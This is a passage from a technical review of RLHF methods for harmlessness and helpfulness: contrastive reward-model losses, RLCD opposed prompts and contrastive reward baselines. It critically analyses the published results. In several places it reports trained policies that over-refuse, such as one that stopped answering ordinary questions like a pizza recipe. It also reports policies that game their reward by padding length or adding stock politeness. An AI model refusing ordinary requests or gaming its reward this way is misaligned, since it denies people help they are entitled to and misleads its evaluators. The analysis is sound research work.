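Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, created SwAV for images. It compares inputs through clusters instead of comparing them directly. The model learns K reference vectors called prototypes, each of which acts as the centre of a cluster. For every copy of an input, the method calculates two sets of proportions over the clusters:

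- a prediction p, which depends on how similar the copy's representation is to each prototype;
- a code q, which also starts from these similarities but adjusts them so that the batch as a whole is spread equally over the prototypes.

The model then has to predict the code of one copy from the representation of the other, in both directions. The loss for copies s and t is

ℓ = −Σₖ qₛ⁽ᵏ⁾ log pₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Σₖ qₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ log pₛ⁽ᵏ⁾

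With two clusters, suppose copy s has the code (0.9, 0.1). The first half of the loss is 0.36 if the prediction from copy t is (0.8, 0.2), and 1.12 if the prediction is (0.3, 0.7). Training therefore moves both copies toward the same cluster. Without the equal split, the model could make the loss very small by assigning every input to one cluster.

Caron and colleagues point out that a batch cannot be split equally among the prototypes if it is too small compared with their number, so they keep about 3,000 representations from earlier batches. Chen and colleagues used batches of 16 comparisons, which give 32 responses for SwAV and 16 differences for SwAV-diff. They report 50 prototypes for SwAV and 20 for SwAV-diff, more than the number of inputs in each case, and don't mention storing earlier representations. If they stored none, each prototype received less than one input per batch on average,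 so the clusters could hardly have grouped similar responses together as intended.

SimCSE may have had a related problem. Chen and colleagues split each batch of 16 comparisons across eight processors, two on each. Unless their code pooled representations across processors, each response was contrasted with three others, and each difference with only one.

### The total loss ignores which response was better

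Chen and colleagues train the reward model on

L = L_rm + β · L_cl

where L_rm is the ranking loss and L_cl is either the SimCSE or the SwAV loss. This β is a different quantity from the weight on the KL penalty. They set it to 1 for both SimCSE variants, 0.1 for SwAV and 0.5 for SwAV-diff.

Only the ranking loss uses the information about which response is better. In the single-response version, swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on any pair leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. In the bank-robbery example, if the refusal's closest neighbour had been a refusal of some other dangerous request, with the same similarity of 0.85, the loss would still have been 0.48. It would have pushed the two good refusals apart as hard as it pushed the refusal away from the harmful advice.

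The difference version uses the labels to decide which representation to subtract from which, but reversing every label in the dataset would leave the contrastive loss unchanged, because every difference would reverse and the similarities between them would stay the same. The contrastive loss also partly opposes the ranking loss. Scoring chosen responses higher requires the differences to share a component along the weights w, whereas the SimCSE loss makes differences from separate pairs less similar. The two losses are compatible if the space has enough dimensions. For example, if differences of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along w and are otherwise at right angles to one another, the similarity between any two is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

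The added loss can therefore help only indirectly. It spreads out the representations, which may make more detail available to the ranking loss. Whether the model uses this detail to detect danger or something irrelevant, such as reply length, still depends on the preference labels.

Gao and colleagues also developed a version of SimCSE that uses labels. Each training example has a sentence, a second sentence that follows from it, and a third that contradicts it. The second serves as the positive and the third as a "hard negative", an example that looks similar to the first sentence but should be embedded far from it. Including the contradictions raised the rank correlation from 0.849 to 0.862. Rejected responses could serve as hard negatives in training a reward model, but Chen and colleagues used only the unlabeled version.

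### Results against standard PPO

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They trained the reward models for one pass through HH-RLHF, with 10% of the comparisons held out, and then ran 2,000 iterations of PPO. The table gives wins, ties and losses against the standard PPO baseline on 100 prompts of each kind, with GPT-4 as the judge.

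| Variant | Harmful prompts | Net | Ordinary prompts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 9 / 86 / 5 | +4 | 26 / 57 / 17 | +9 |
| SwAV-diff | 12 / 82 / 6 | +6 | 30 / 50 / 20 | +10 |
| SimCSE | 66 / 27 / 7 | +59 | 35 / 44 / 21 | +14 |
| SimCSE-diff | 23 / 67 / 10 | +13 | 29 / 51 / 20 | +9 |

Every net win rate is positive, so on these figures no variant gained harmlessness by losing helpfulness. But the gains are mostly small. With 100 prompts, the two SwAV results on harmful prompts could easily be chance, and ties were by far the most common outcome there. Only SimCSE shows a large improvement in harmlessness, with 66 wins against 7 losses. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts, but it comes from a single trained policy.

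The policies also beat the SFT model and the DPO model on both kinds of prompt:

| Variant | Harmful, vs SFT | Harmful, vs DPO | Ordinary, vs SFT | Ordinary, vs DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 69 / 11 / 20 | 44 / 19 / 37 | 43 / 40 / 17 | 70 / 19 / 11 |
| SwAV-diff | 67 / 16 / 17 | 45 / 39 / 16 | 51 / 33 / 16 | 58 / 28 / 14 |
| SimCSE | 76 / 11 / 13 | 48 / 42 / 10 | 39 / 50 / 11 | 72 / 18 / 10 |
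| SimCSE-diff | 74 / 12 / 14 | 44 / 24 / 32 | 44 / 36 / 20 | 70 / 16 / 14 |

The wide margins over SFT are not evidence for the contrastive losses, since standard PPO also learned from the preference data. On ordinary prompts, the policies beat DPO by more than they beat SFT, which suggests that this DPO model was not very helpful and was therefore a weak baseline.

Chen and colleagues call the gains in helpfulness over standard PPO modest and suggest that a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may be the cause. Their figures barely support this. If the conflict were limiting helpfulness, the gains should be larger on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, but that is clearly true only of SimCSE. SwAV and SwAV-diff did slightly better on ordinary prompts, and SimCSE-diff did about equally well on both. A simpler explanation is that, apart from SimCSE on harmful prompts, the contrastive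 losses had a small effect on everything.

### Why SimCSE stands out on harmful prompts

SimCSE's large win over standard PPO is hard to reconcile with the comparisons against SFT. On harmful prompts, all four variants beat the SFT model by similar margins, with net win rates of 49 to 63 points. If SimCSE were far safer than standard PPO and the SwAV variants were only about as safe as standard PPO, SimCSE should have beaten the SFT model by much more than the SwAV variants did.

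The Bradley–Terry model offers a rough check. With ties ignored, a variant's win-to-loss ratio against SFT divided by its ratio against standard PPO gives an estimate of standard PPO's ratio against SFT. All four variants should give about the same estimate.

| Variant | Wins : losses vs SFT | Wins : losses vs standard PPO | Implied share of wins for standard PPO over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 69 : 20 | 9 : 5 | 66% |
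| SwAV-diff | 67 : 17 | 12 : 6 | 66% |
| SimCSE | 76 : 13 | 66 : 7 | 38% |
| SimCSE-diff | 74 : 14 | 23 : 10 | 70% |

The results for three variants imply that standard PPO made the SFT model safer, as one would expect, but SimCSE's results imply that it made the model less safe. On ordinary prompts, the same calculation gives between 60% and 68% for all four variants. This check is only suggestive because some of the counts are small, and a similar calculation using the DPO results gives scattered estimates in which SimCSE doesn't stand out. Still, SimCSE's result against standard PPO on harmful prompts fits poorly with most of the others, and the case for a large safety gain depends on that result.

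One possible explanation is that SimCSE changed how the policy refused more than how often it refused. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user calls their child dumb and asks for more words with that meaning. The standard PPO policy replies that it is a language model and cannot understand or respond to the question. The SimCSE policy also declines, but adds that every child has strengths and suggests tutoring. Neither reply is harmful, but the second is better. If most of the 66 wins were of this kind, SimCSE won mainly by giving the friendlier of two safe answers. This would be an improvement, close to the "hostage negotiation" that Bai and colleagues wanted, but it would not mean that the policy complied with fewer dangerous requests. GPT-4 could have counted such replies as wins because it was instructed to judge helpfulness and harmlessness together.

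In this example, the user asked for synonyms of an ordinary word, and all three published replies refused. Chen and colleagues had no test set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, so their results provide no evidence about over-refusal.

In the January 2024 report, Wang and colleagues had already combined contrastive losses with the ranking loss and described the gains as slight. This is another reason for caution, because slight gains fit the three smaller results much better than they fit the 66% for SimCSE.

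### Helpfulness on standard benchmarks

The evidence on helpfulness is more consistent. Besides their own 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues used two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a baseline's on difficult prompts. Their baseline was standard PPO, so a policy that performed equally well would score 50%.

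| Policy | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard win rate | Average length on Arena-Hard (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.82 | 50.0% | 338 |
| SwAV | 6.22 | 54.9% | 395 |
| SwAV-diff | 6.11 | 55.3% | 366 |
| SimCSE | 6.02 | 54.1% | 362 |
| SimCSE-diff | 6.53 | 56.8% | 382 |

All four variants scored above the baseline on both benchmarks, and none of the reported confidence intervals on Arena-Hard includes 50%. These results are better evidence than the 100-prompt test that helpfulness did not fall. Part of the gain may come from length, because the answers were 7% to 17% longer than the baseline's and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. SimCSE had the smallest gain on both benchmarks but the largest on Chen and colleagues' own helpfulness prompts, so the differences between the variants are not reliable. Neither benchmark was designed to test how a model handles dangerous requests.

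Chen and colleagues also report win rates on summaries of Reddit posts, where the variants had net gains of 4 to 29 points over standard PPO. These results add little evidence, since GPT-4 was instructed to assess the potential harm of each summary instead of its quality.

### Reward-model accuracy

If the contrastive losses work as intended, the reward models should also agree more often with human preferences. The improvement was small:

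| Reward model | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries | WebGPT | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 73.69% | 73.22% | 60.21% | 52.05% |
| SwAV | 74.09% | 73.75% | 62.77% | 53.11% |
| SwAV-diff | 73.59% | 73.13% | 62.10% | 53.51% |
| SimCSE | 74.58% | 73.48% | 60.35% | 53.69% |
| SimCSE-diff | 73.77% | 73.40% | 62.10% | 54.34% |

On HH-RLHF, the best variant gained 0.89 points and one variant lost 0.10. Chen and colleagues put more weight on WebGPT and SHP, two preference datasets the reward models had not trained on, where all four variants improved. The largest gain was 2.56 points, but accuracy on SHP stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

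Accuracy is an imperfect measure when labels are noisy, because a reward model that correctly rejects a mislabeled response is marked wrong. The HH-RLHF figure also combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so it doesn't show whether SimCSE's gain came from the harmlessness comparisons, as one would expect if the reward model were responsible for the 66% win rate.

Even if a reward model's accuracy rises only slightly, the policy can still benefit, because the scores can be better spaced without many pairs changing order. Chen and colleagues report steadier rewards during PPO, but each curve comes from a different reward model with its own scale, so a smooth curve may reflect a better training signal or just scores that vary less.

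### Differences besides the added loss

The contrastive and standard reward models also differed in batch size, which could affect the results. Chen and colleagues trained the contrastive models with a batch size of 16 and the standard one with 32, at the same learning rate and for one pass through the data. With about 153,000 training comparisons, the contrastive models each received about 9,600 updates and the standard one about 4,800. The extra updates could by themselves improve a reward model that had not finished learning.

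Dropout is another difference. Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking loss on the perturbed copies as well as the originals, so the contrastive reward models learned to rank responses under random noise. Training with this noise is a common way to make a model generalise better, and it doesn't need a contrastive loss. A reward model with dropout and β = 0 would have isolated the effect of the contrastive loss, but they did not report one.

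Their tests of different SwAV settings come close to this comparison. With 20 prototypes, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 74.09% at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Making the contrastive loss ten times weaker did not change this accuracy, which suggests that the loss contributed little to it. Raising β to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 72.43%, below that of the standard reward model.

The number of prototypes mattered more than the choice of method. Holding β at 0.1 gives these figures:

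| Prototypes | 20 | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HH-RLHF | 74.09% | 73.59% | 72.33% | 73.59% | 72.94% |

Chen and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of stability, but the range is 1.76 points, about twice the largest gain that any contrastive method achieved over the standard reward model. Only the setting with 20 prototypes beat that model. There is no clear trend, and with 2,000 prototypes for a batch of 32 responses, the clusters can't have meant much. Training the same model several times might produce similar variation, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing this.

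The published settings for SwAV also conflict. Chen and colleagues state that they used 50 prototypes, which scored 73.59% in their test, but their main results list 74.09%, the score for 20 prototypes. If the stated setting is right, SwAV's gain of 0.40 points on HH-RLHF becomes a loss of 0.10.

Accuracy was even more sensitive to dropout. Raising dropout from 5% to 10%, the rate that worked best for Gao and colleagues, lowered SwAV's accuracy to 73.34%. Accuracy fell to 59.86% at 30% dropout, and at 50% the reward model did no better than guessing.

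The contrastive runs and the standard PPO baseline may also have differed in their KL penalty. The contrastive runs had none, but Chen and colleagues do not make clear whether the baseline also ran without one. A penalty on the baseline alone would have kept its policy closer to the SFT model and made the baseline easier to beat.

All four variants used the smaller batch and dropout, which could explain the small gains they shared. These two differences can't explain why SimCSE alone did so well on harmful prompts. That result might come from the SimCSE loss itself, a lucky training run, or the judge's preference for a certain style of refusal. Repeating the training with several random seeds would help separate a real effect from luck.

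### Later work

Neither Chen and colleagues nor any other group appears to have published a replication of this experiment in 2025 or 2026. The *MOSS-RLHF* repository has code for training a reward model with the relabeled data, but its documentation does not mention the contrastive loss. Another group would probably have to write the code for that loss from the paper's description and resolve the conflict over the number of prototypes on its own.

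Contrastive learning has since spread to other parts of reinforcement learning. *CLIPO* (2026) uses it to train the policy on problems with checkable answers, where the basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It adds a contrastive reward that draws the representations of better solutions together and pushes those of worse ones away. Unlike Chen and colleagues' losses, this reward depends on the quality of the solution. A checkable answer makes quality easy to judge, but most requests that test harmlessness have no equivalent.

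The closest recent evidence on reward models comes from Xie and colleagues, who changed the ranking loss directly instead of adding a contrastive one. They multiply the loss for each pair by

μ / (‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance between the two responses in a pair, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance counts about double, and a pair at twice the average counts about half. This gives close pairs a stronger correction without forcing all representations apart. Xie and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate for the standard reward models, which makes their baseline fairer than one trained with a different batch size.

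Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two preference datasets. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points in all four combinations. Accuracy on safety hardly changed in two of them, rose by 2.5 points in one and fell by 1.1 in the other. They did not test SimCSE or SwAV, or train policies with reinforcement learning. Still, the safety results agree with their measurements of distance, because correcting for distance would do little for safety if refusals and harmful answers are already far apart. This makes a large safety gain from label-free separation less plausible, unless the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF are much closer together than the safety pairs in RewardBench. They may be, since workers often had to choose between two poor replies.

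## Building the contrast from response prefixes or opposed prompts

The contrastive losses of Chen and colleagues made almost no use of people's preferences between responses. Two other methods contrast a good response with a bad one. Nath and colleagues add a loss that compares parts of a preferred response with each other and with parts of the rejected one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) keep the ordinary reward model and change its training data. They ask a language model for a good reply and a bad reply to the same conversation, then label the first as preferred.

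Both groups report better results than their baselines, but neither tested whether a single assistant became safer without becoming less helpful. Nath and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for mathematics, and Yang and colleagues trained separate policies for harmlessness and helpfulness.

### Comparing parts of a response

A reward model forms a representation at every token, which encodes the text up to that point. The score normally depends only on the last one. Nath and colleagues also train the earlier ones. From each preference pair they draw two pairs of positions at random:

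- a positive pair, with both positions in the preferred response, the later one serving as the "goal state";
- a negative pair, with one position in the preferred response and the other in the rejected response.

Written as a quantity to minimise, the contrastive loss is

L_cl = −log σ(f⁺) − log(1 − σ(f⁻))

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the cosine similarities of the positive and negative pairs. The total is L_rm + 0.5 · L_cl, with L_rm again the ranking loss. Suppose that an early and a late part of a good answer about a wine stain have a similarity of 0.8, and that the good answer has a similarity of 0.6 to the reply that suggests looking it up. The loss is 0.37 + 1.04 = 1.41. If training lowers the second similarity to −0.2, the loss falls to 0.97.

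The idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how likely an action is to lead to a particular goal. If the early parts of good responses resemble good endings, the similarity between an unfinished response and a typical good ending indicates whether the response is going well. This worked to some extent in mathematics. In one example, the similarity dropped at the step where a solution multiplied two numbers it shouldn't have. Nath and colleagues also discarded sampled solutions whose similarity fell below zero at any token. The majority answer among the rest was right on 59.6% of MATH benchmark problems, up from 55.6%.

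The preference label matters less in this loss than the description suggests. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" would leave the negative pairs the same on average, because each would still join a position in one response to a position in the other. Only the positive pairs would change, joining two positions in the originally rejected response instead of two in the chosen one. The loss therefore trains the model to tell the two responses apart and to represent the preferred one consistently, but the ranking loss is still needed to train the model to score the preferred one higher.

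The choice of negatives mattered a lot. Nath and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. On five mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, the average was 0.80 with the ranking loss alone and 0.83 with the contrastive loss. When they took the goal states from arbitrary responses instead, the average fell to 0.77, lower than with the ranking loss alone. The negatives in SimCSE are similarly arbitrary.

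### A pooled result on HH-RLHF

For general conversation, Nath and colleagues trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on HH-RLHF. Test accuracy was 68.2% with the ranking loss alone and 70.5% with the contrastive loss added. With about 8,550 test pairs, the 2.3-point gap is too large to come from the choice of pairs, although each figure seems to come from one training run.

They report no separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the overall gain of 2.3 points doesn't show whether both improved. A gain of 2.3 points on each would produce that total, but so would a gain of 4 points on helpfulness and a loss of 2.3 points on harmlessness, if about 73% of the test pairs concern helpfulness, as in the dataset as a whole.

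The baseline also looks weak. Chen and colleagues exceeded 73% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs using smaller models and the ranking loss alone, as did Tanwar and Atanasova. The contrastive model scored below both, though the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. One possible reason is the learning rate, which was 11 times the one Nath and colleagues used for mathematics. The contrastive loss may have partly compensated for a poor setting instead of improving on a well-trained reward model.

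Nath and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning experiment more carefully, using PPO on mathematical problems with the same settings for both reward models and averaging four runs. The contrastive reward model raised the policy's accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across seven benchmarks, so a better reward model did produce a better policy there. In mathematics, however, a wrong step often invalidates everything after it, whereas a harmful response may begin with a polite warning and then give dangerous instructions, or begin badly and end in a refusal.

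For conversation, they steered Llama 3 as it wrote instead of training a policy, favouring continuations whose representations were similar to the average representation of 20 highly rated answers. GPT-4 preferred the steered answers for helpfulness 54.8% of the time, against 45.2% for a model fine-tuned on the same examples. It also preferred them for correctness, coherence and complexity, with the largest margin on complexity. They did not measure harmlessness.

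### Pairs from two opposed prompts

Yang and colleagues wanted to get preference pairs without human labels. The usual method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and then judges which is better. The two responses are often about equally good, and a small model's judgement between them is mostly noise.

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) avoids the judging step. Just before the assistant's reply, it adds a short description in brackets, such as "ethical response" in the positive prompt and "toxic response" in the negative one. The same model responds to both prompts, and the reply to the positive prompt automatically becomes the chosen response. The rest is ordinary RLHF, with no extra loss term.

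In one harmlessness example, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation, and the assistant suggests forged documents and false rumours. The user then wants to accuse the person of being a paedophile. With RLAIF, one reply suggested a tweet making the accusation, and the other suggested a vaguer insult. Both helped with the smear, but the judging model gave the second a 58% chance of being better. With RLCD, the positive prompt led to a reply that called the plan a bad idea, said the claim was probably false and warned of serious consequences. The negative prompt led to one that encouraged the user to go ahead, so training on this pair favours discouraging the smear.

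Other pairs are less clear. When a user asked how to vandalise a mailbox, the 30-billion-parameter model's reply to the positive prompt said it could help in many ways but gave no specific advice. Its reply to the negative prompt mostly condemned the user for asking. RLCD still labels the reply to the positive prompt as preferred.

Yang and colleagues estimated how often such labels were right by checking them against a reward model trained on human preferences:

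| Model that wrote the pairs | RLAIF, harmlessness | RLCD, harmlessness | RLAIF, helpfulness | RLCD, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 44% | 54% | 56% | 68% |
| 30 billion parameters | 46% | 60% | 66% | 74% |

RLCD's labels were more accurate in every case, but their accuracy for harmlessness was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the checking model, which was trained on the flawed harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF.

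### Results at both model sizes

The policy was always a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The two sizes in the results are those of the model that wrote the preference pairs. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF and with context distillation, which fine-tunes the model to imitate the replies to the positive prompts.

Human annotators compared 200 pairs of responses per test on an eight-point scale, converted so that 4.5 is a tie and higher scores favour RLCD. GPT-4 picked the better response in each of 1,000 pairs. Each cell gives the average human score, then the share of pairs in which GPT-4 chose RLCD.

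| Pairs written by, and opponent | Harmlessness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLAIF | 5.62 / 84.8% | 4.64 / 71.0% | 5.88 / 85.4% |
| 7B, context distillation | 4.51 / 69.7% | 4.69 / 67.7% | 5.73 / 89.5% |
| 30B, RLAIF | 4.71 / 60.3% | 4.50 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 47.8% |
| 30B, context distillation | 4.80 / 64.5% | 4.88 / 69.3% | 5.72 / 74.9% |

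With pairs from the smaller model, RLCD clearly beat RLAIF on both goals. The evidence for greater harmlessness is weaker in the other three rows. Human annotators found RLCD and context distillation equally harmless at 7B, although GPT-4 favoured RLCD in 70% of cases. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error for the human scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, the average of 200 scores would have a margin of error of about 0.28, larger than RLCD's lead over RLAIF at 30B.

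RLCD's advantage over RLAIF shrank at 30B because the larger model was a better judge. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping RLCD's pairs but having the model relabel them. GPT-4 judged the policy trained on the original labels more harmless than the one trained on the new labels in 86% of cases at 7B, but only 55% at 30B. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so labels taken from the prompt may no longer be better than labels from a strong judge.

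None of these baselines is standard PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced 20% of the pairs in both RLCD and RLAIF with human-labeled ones. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD at 7B, but the rate fell to 69% for harmlessness and 56% for helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The results therefore show that opposed prompts can be a better source of artificial preferences than a weak AI judge, but they don't show an improvement over ordinary RLHF.

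### A separate policy for each goal

RLCD trained a separate policy for each goal, using different prompts, preference pairs and test sets. Its wins for harmlessness and for helpfulness on ordinary prompts therefore don't show that a single policy improved at both.

Yang and colleagues also scored the harmlessness policy for helpfulness, but only on the harmlessness prompts. Human raters judged it tied or modestly ahead there, so the gain in harmlessness didn't come from visibly less useful replies to those prompts. The prompts include some everyday questions as well as harmful requests. But Yang and colleagues report no test of this policy on the helpfulness prompts, so a loss of helpfulness on ordinary requests for advice or information could have gone unnoticed.

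Two further experiments suggest that the risk is real. Three of the 16 harmlessness descriptions used in the positive prompts also asked for a helpful response, which protected helpfulness to some degree. When Yang and colleagues used only descriptions such as "harmless" and "non-toxic", the policy still beat RLAIF on harmlessness in 80% of GPT-4's comparisons, but its replies were often irrelevant to the conversation, because a meaningless reply is an easy way to avoid harm.

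In the other experiment, the RLAIF judge's prompt included worked examples that concerned only harmlessness, which improved its judgments. With pairs from the 30B model, GPT-4 then found RLAIF more harmless than RLCD in 58% of cases and less helpful in 57%. The RLAIF policy had mostly stopped answering. When asked for insults about Filipinos, it said it wasn't sure how to help, and it gave nearly the same reply to someone who had mentioned a flight to Atlanta. When asked how to make deep-dish pizza, it said only that it knew how but it would take a long time.

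### How a prompt can teach surface style

The reward model learns different things from the two methods. Nath and colleagues start with human choices, so the contrast reflects whatever made people prefer one response, including their mistakes. In RLCD, the chosen and rejected responses differ in whatever ways the two descriptions changed the model's writing. Harmfulness should be one such difference, but length, tone and politeness may be others.

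Yang and colleagues use a simple statistical model of the prompts' effect. A reply's true harmlessness varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and switching from the negative to the positive prompt raises that average by Δ. The label is right with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 3 would make 98% of labels right. Taken at face value, the measured accuracies of 54% and 60% imply shifts of only 0.14 and 0.36.

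Adding a second, independent feature to this model shows how style gets into the reward. If the prompts shift harmlessness by Δ_h and some feature of style by Δ_s, the reward model that best fits the pairs is

r = Δ_h · harmlessness + Δ_s · style

The reward weights each feature by how much the prompts shift it, whether or not people care about that feature. If the positive prompt raises harmlessness by 0.36 and politeness by 0.72, politeness counts twice as much. PPO can then raise the reward simply by making every reply more polite.

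In early trials, Yang and colleagues found that the policy quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the descriptions. They also recommend making the two prompts nearly identical in form, which should keep unwanted differences small but does not remove those that come with the attribute itself, such as an apologetic tone in harmless replies.

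The final harmlessness policy's replies still seemed formulaic. When it was trained on pairs from the 7B model, only 43% of the two-word sequences in a sample of its replies were distinct, compared with 77% for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repetitive wording in refusals, though refusing was often appropriate. The difference nearly disappeared with pairs from the 30B model.

Answer length is the clearest problem with the helpfulness results. RLCD's three large wins in human ratings on ordinary prompts came when its answers were about three times as long as the opponent's. In its near-tie with RLAIF at 30B, they were only 1.3 times as long. The longer answers may have been more useful, but the reward model had also learned to score longer answers higher in general.

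Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested this independently on 40,000 of RLCD's helpfulness pairs. The chosen response was longer in 63% of them. After PPO, the average answer grew from 59 to 94 tokens, and only 27% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The policy trained with this formula beat the SFT model in 64% of comparisons by AI judges, compared with 63% for the policy trained with the reward model.

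Picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model had a win rate of only 52%, so longer text alone did not produce those wins. PPO with a length reward and a KL penalty apparently also made the answers more descriptive. Still, a high win rate for helpfulness does not show that the reward model had learned much about helpfulness. Removing the length bias is also hard. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter responses were chosen equally often, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

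### Successors and related methods

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), the most direct successor to RLCD, addresses the problem that a positive prompt does not guarantee a better reply. It uses the opposed prompts again to score the finished replies, and trains with DPO instead of PPO. The scoring should help with pairs like the one about the mailbox, where the automatic label is doubtful.

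A similar weakness appears in *RLCSD* (2026), which compares a model's token probabilities when the prompt contains a correct hint and when it contains a wrong one. In one analysis of wrong answers, the signal from a single wrong hint pointed in the wrong direction 51% of the time. Averaging over several wrong hints reduced this to under 8%. RLCD has 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness but uses only one for each preference pair, so averaging might help there too, although *RLCSD* is a method for tasks with checkable answers.

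Making the chosen and rejected responses more different does not always improve safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and tried to jailbreak them. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, between 30% and 66% of attacks succeeded. When that model wrote both and a reward model ranked them, between 1% and 29% succeeded. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the others almost perfectly, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of safe behaviour. Safety was best when the chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to tell apart.

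In RLCD, one model writes both responses, so they don't differ in authorship, but opposed prompts can introduce another easy cue. It is unclear what that cue is. In one test, matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses lowered the success rate of attacks only from 51% to 49%, and removing formatting differences did not lower it at all. The study found almost no difference on general benchmarks, but it ran those on separately trained models, so it has the same gap as RLCD.

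*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used preference pairs for helpfulness but not for safety. It matched the overall lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the helpfulness pairs, though Singhal and colleagues' results suggest this precaution may not be enough. For safety, it trained a reward model on single responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". These labels can record that two replies are both unacceptable, which a preference pair cannot do.

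*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) trains a small reward model on the internal representations at the end of each sentence in chosen and rejected responses. Nath and colleagues did something similar with random tokens. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for agreement between the safety scores of its internal representation and its final text, in order to prevent safe answers that follow unsafe reasoning.

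No successor from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a single policy for both harmlessness and helpfulness against standard PPO. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that take images as well as text, does build both goals into its preference pairs. It scores every candidate response with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, and sets the balance between them on held-out data. It also builds contrast into the requests by pairing original images with edited versions. Such pairs could teach a model to distinguish dangerous requests from similar safe ones, which neither RLCD nor Nath and colleagues' loss directly trains it to do.

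## Subtracting the reward of baseline responses

The contrastive losses change how the reward model learns, and RLCD changes the data it learns from. Shen and colleagues keep the reward model as it is and change the reward that PPO receives. They subtract the reward that the SFT model typically earns on a prompt from the reward of each new response to it. On HH-RLHF, a policy trained this way did better than standard PPO on both harmful and ordinary prompts. The subtraction is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because it cannot change which policy is best. They also rescaled the reward after the subtraction, which can change the best policy.

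### Computing the contrastive reward

For a new response y to prompt x, the contrastive reward is

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ)

where y₁ to yₖ are the k baseline responses that Shen and colleagues sample from the SFT model in advance. They then multiply r_c by a factor λ, the same for all prompts, and run PPO on the result with the usual KL penalty:

λ = running mean of r / running mean of r_c

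In a made-up example with k = 5, an easy prompt asks how to remove a wine stain, and the SFT model answers it well. A hard prompt asks for help with a robbery, and the SFT model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rewards | 3.4, 3.2, 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.6, −1.0, −1.2 |
| Mean of baseline rewards | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Reward of new response | 3.5 | 0.5 |
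| Contrastive reward | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Contrastive reward × λ | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The new answer about the stain has a much higher raw score, but it is only a little better than the SFT model's usual answer. The new reply to the robbery request has a raw score of just 0.5, but it improves more on the usual reply, so its contrastive reward is twice as large. If the running means covered only these two responses, the raw mean would be 2.0 and the contrastive mean 0.75, giving λ = 2.67. Multiplying the contrastive rewards by λ brings their mean back to 2.0.

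Shen and colleagues started from a PPO implementation that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. They found that this deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards kept shrinking, and that removing the division worked better. They then reasoned that subtracting a baseline without rescaling would be much like lowering the learning rate, so they compensated with the factor λ, which replaced the division.

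### Results against standard PPO

Shen and colleagues trained both the reward model and the policy on a mix of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. They therefore tested the same policy for helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas RLCD used separate policies. The table compares their method with standard PPO on about 100 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Judge | Wins / ties / losses (%) | Net |
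|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | GPT-4 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 | +11.0 |
| Harmful | GPT-4 plus human votes | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | +17.7 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 | +9.8 |
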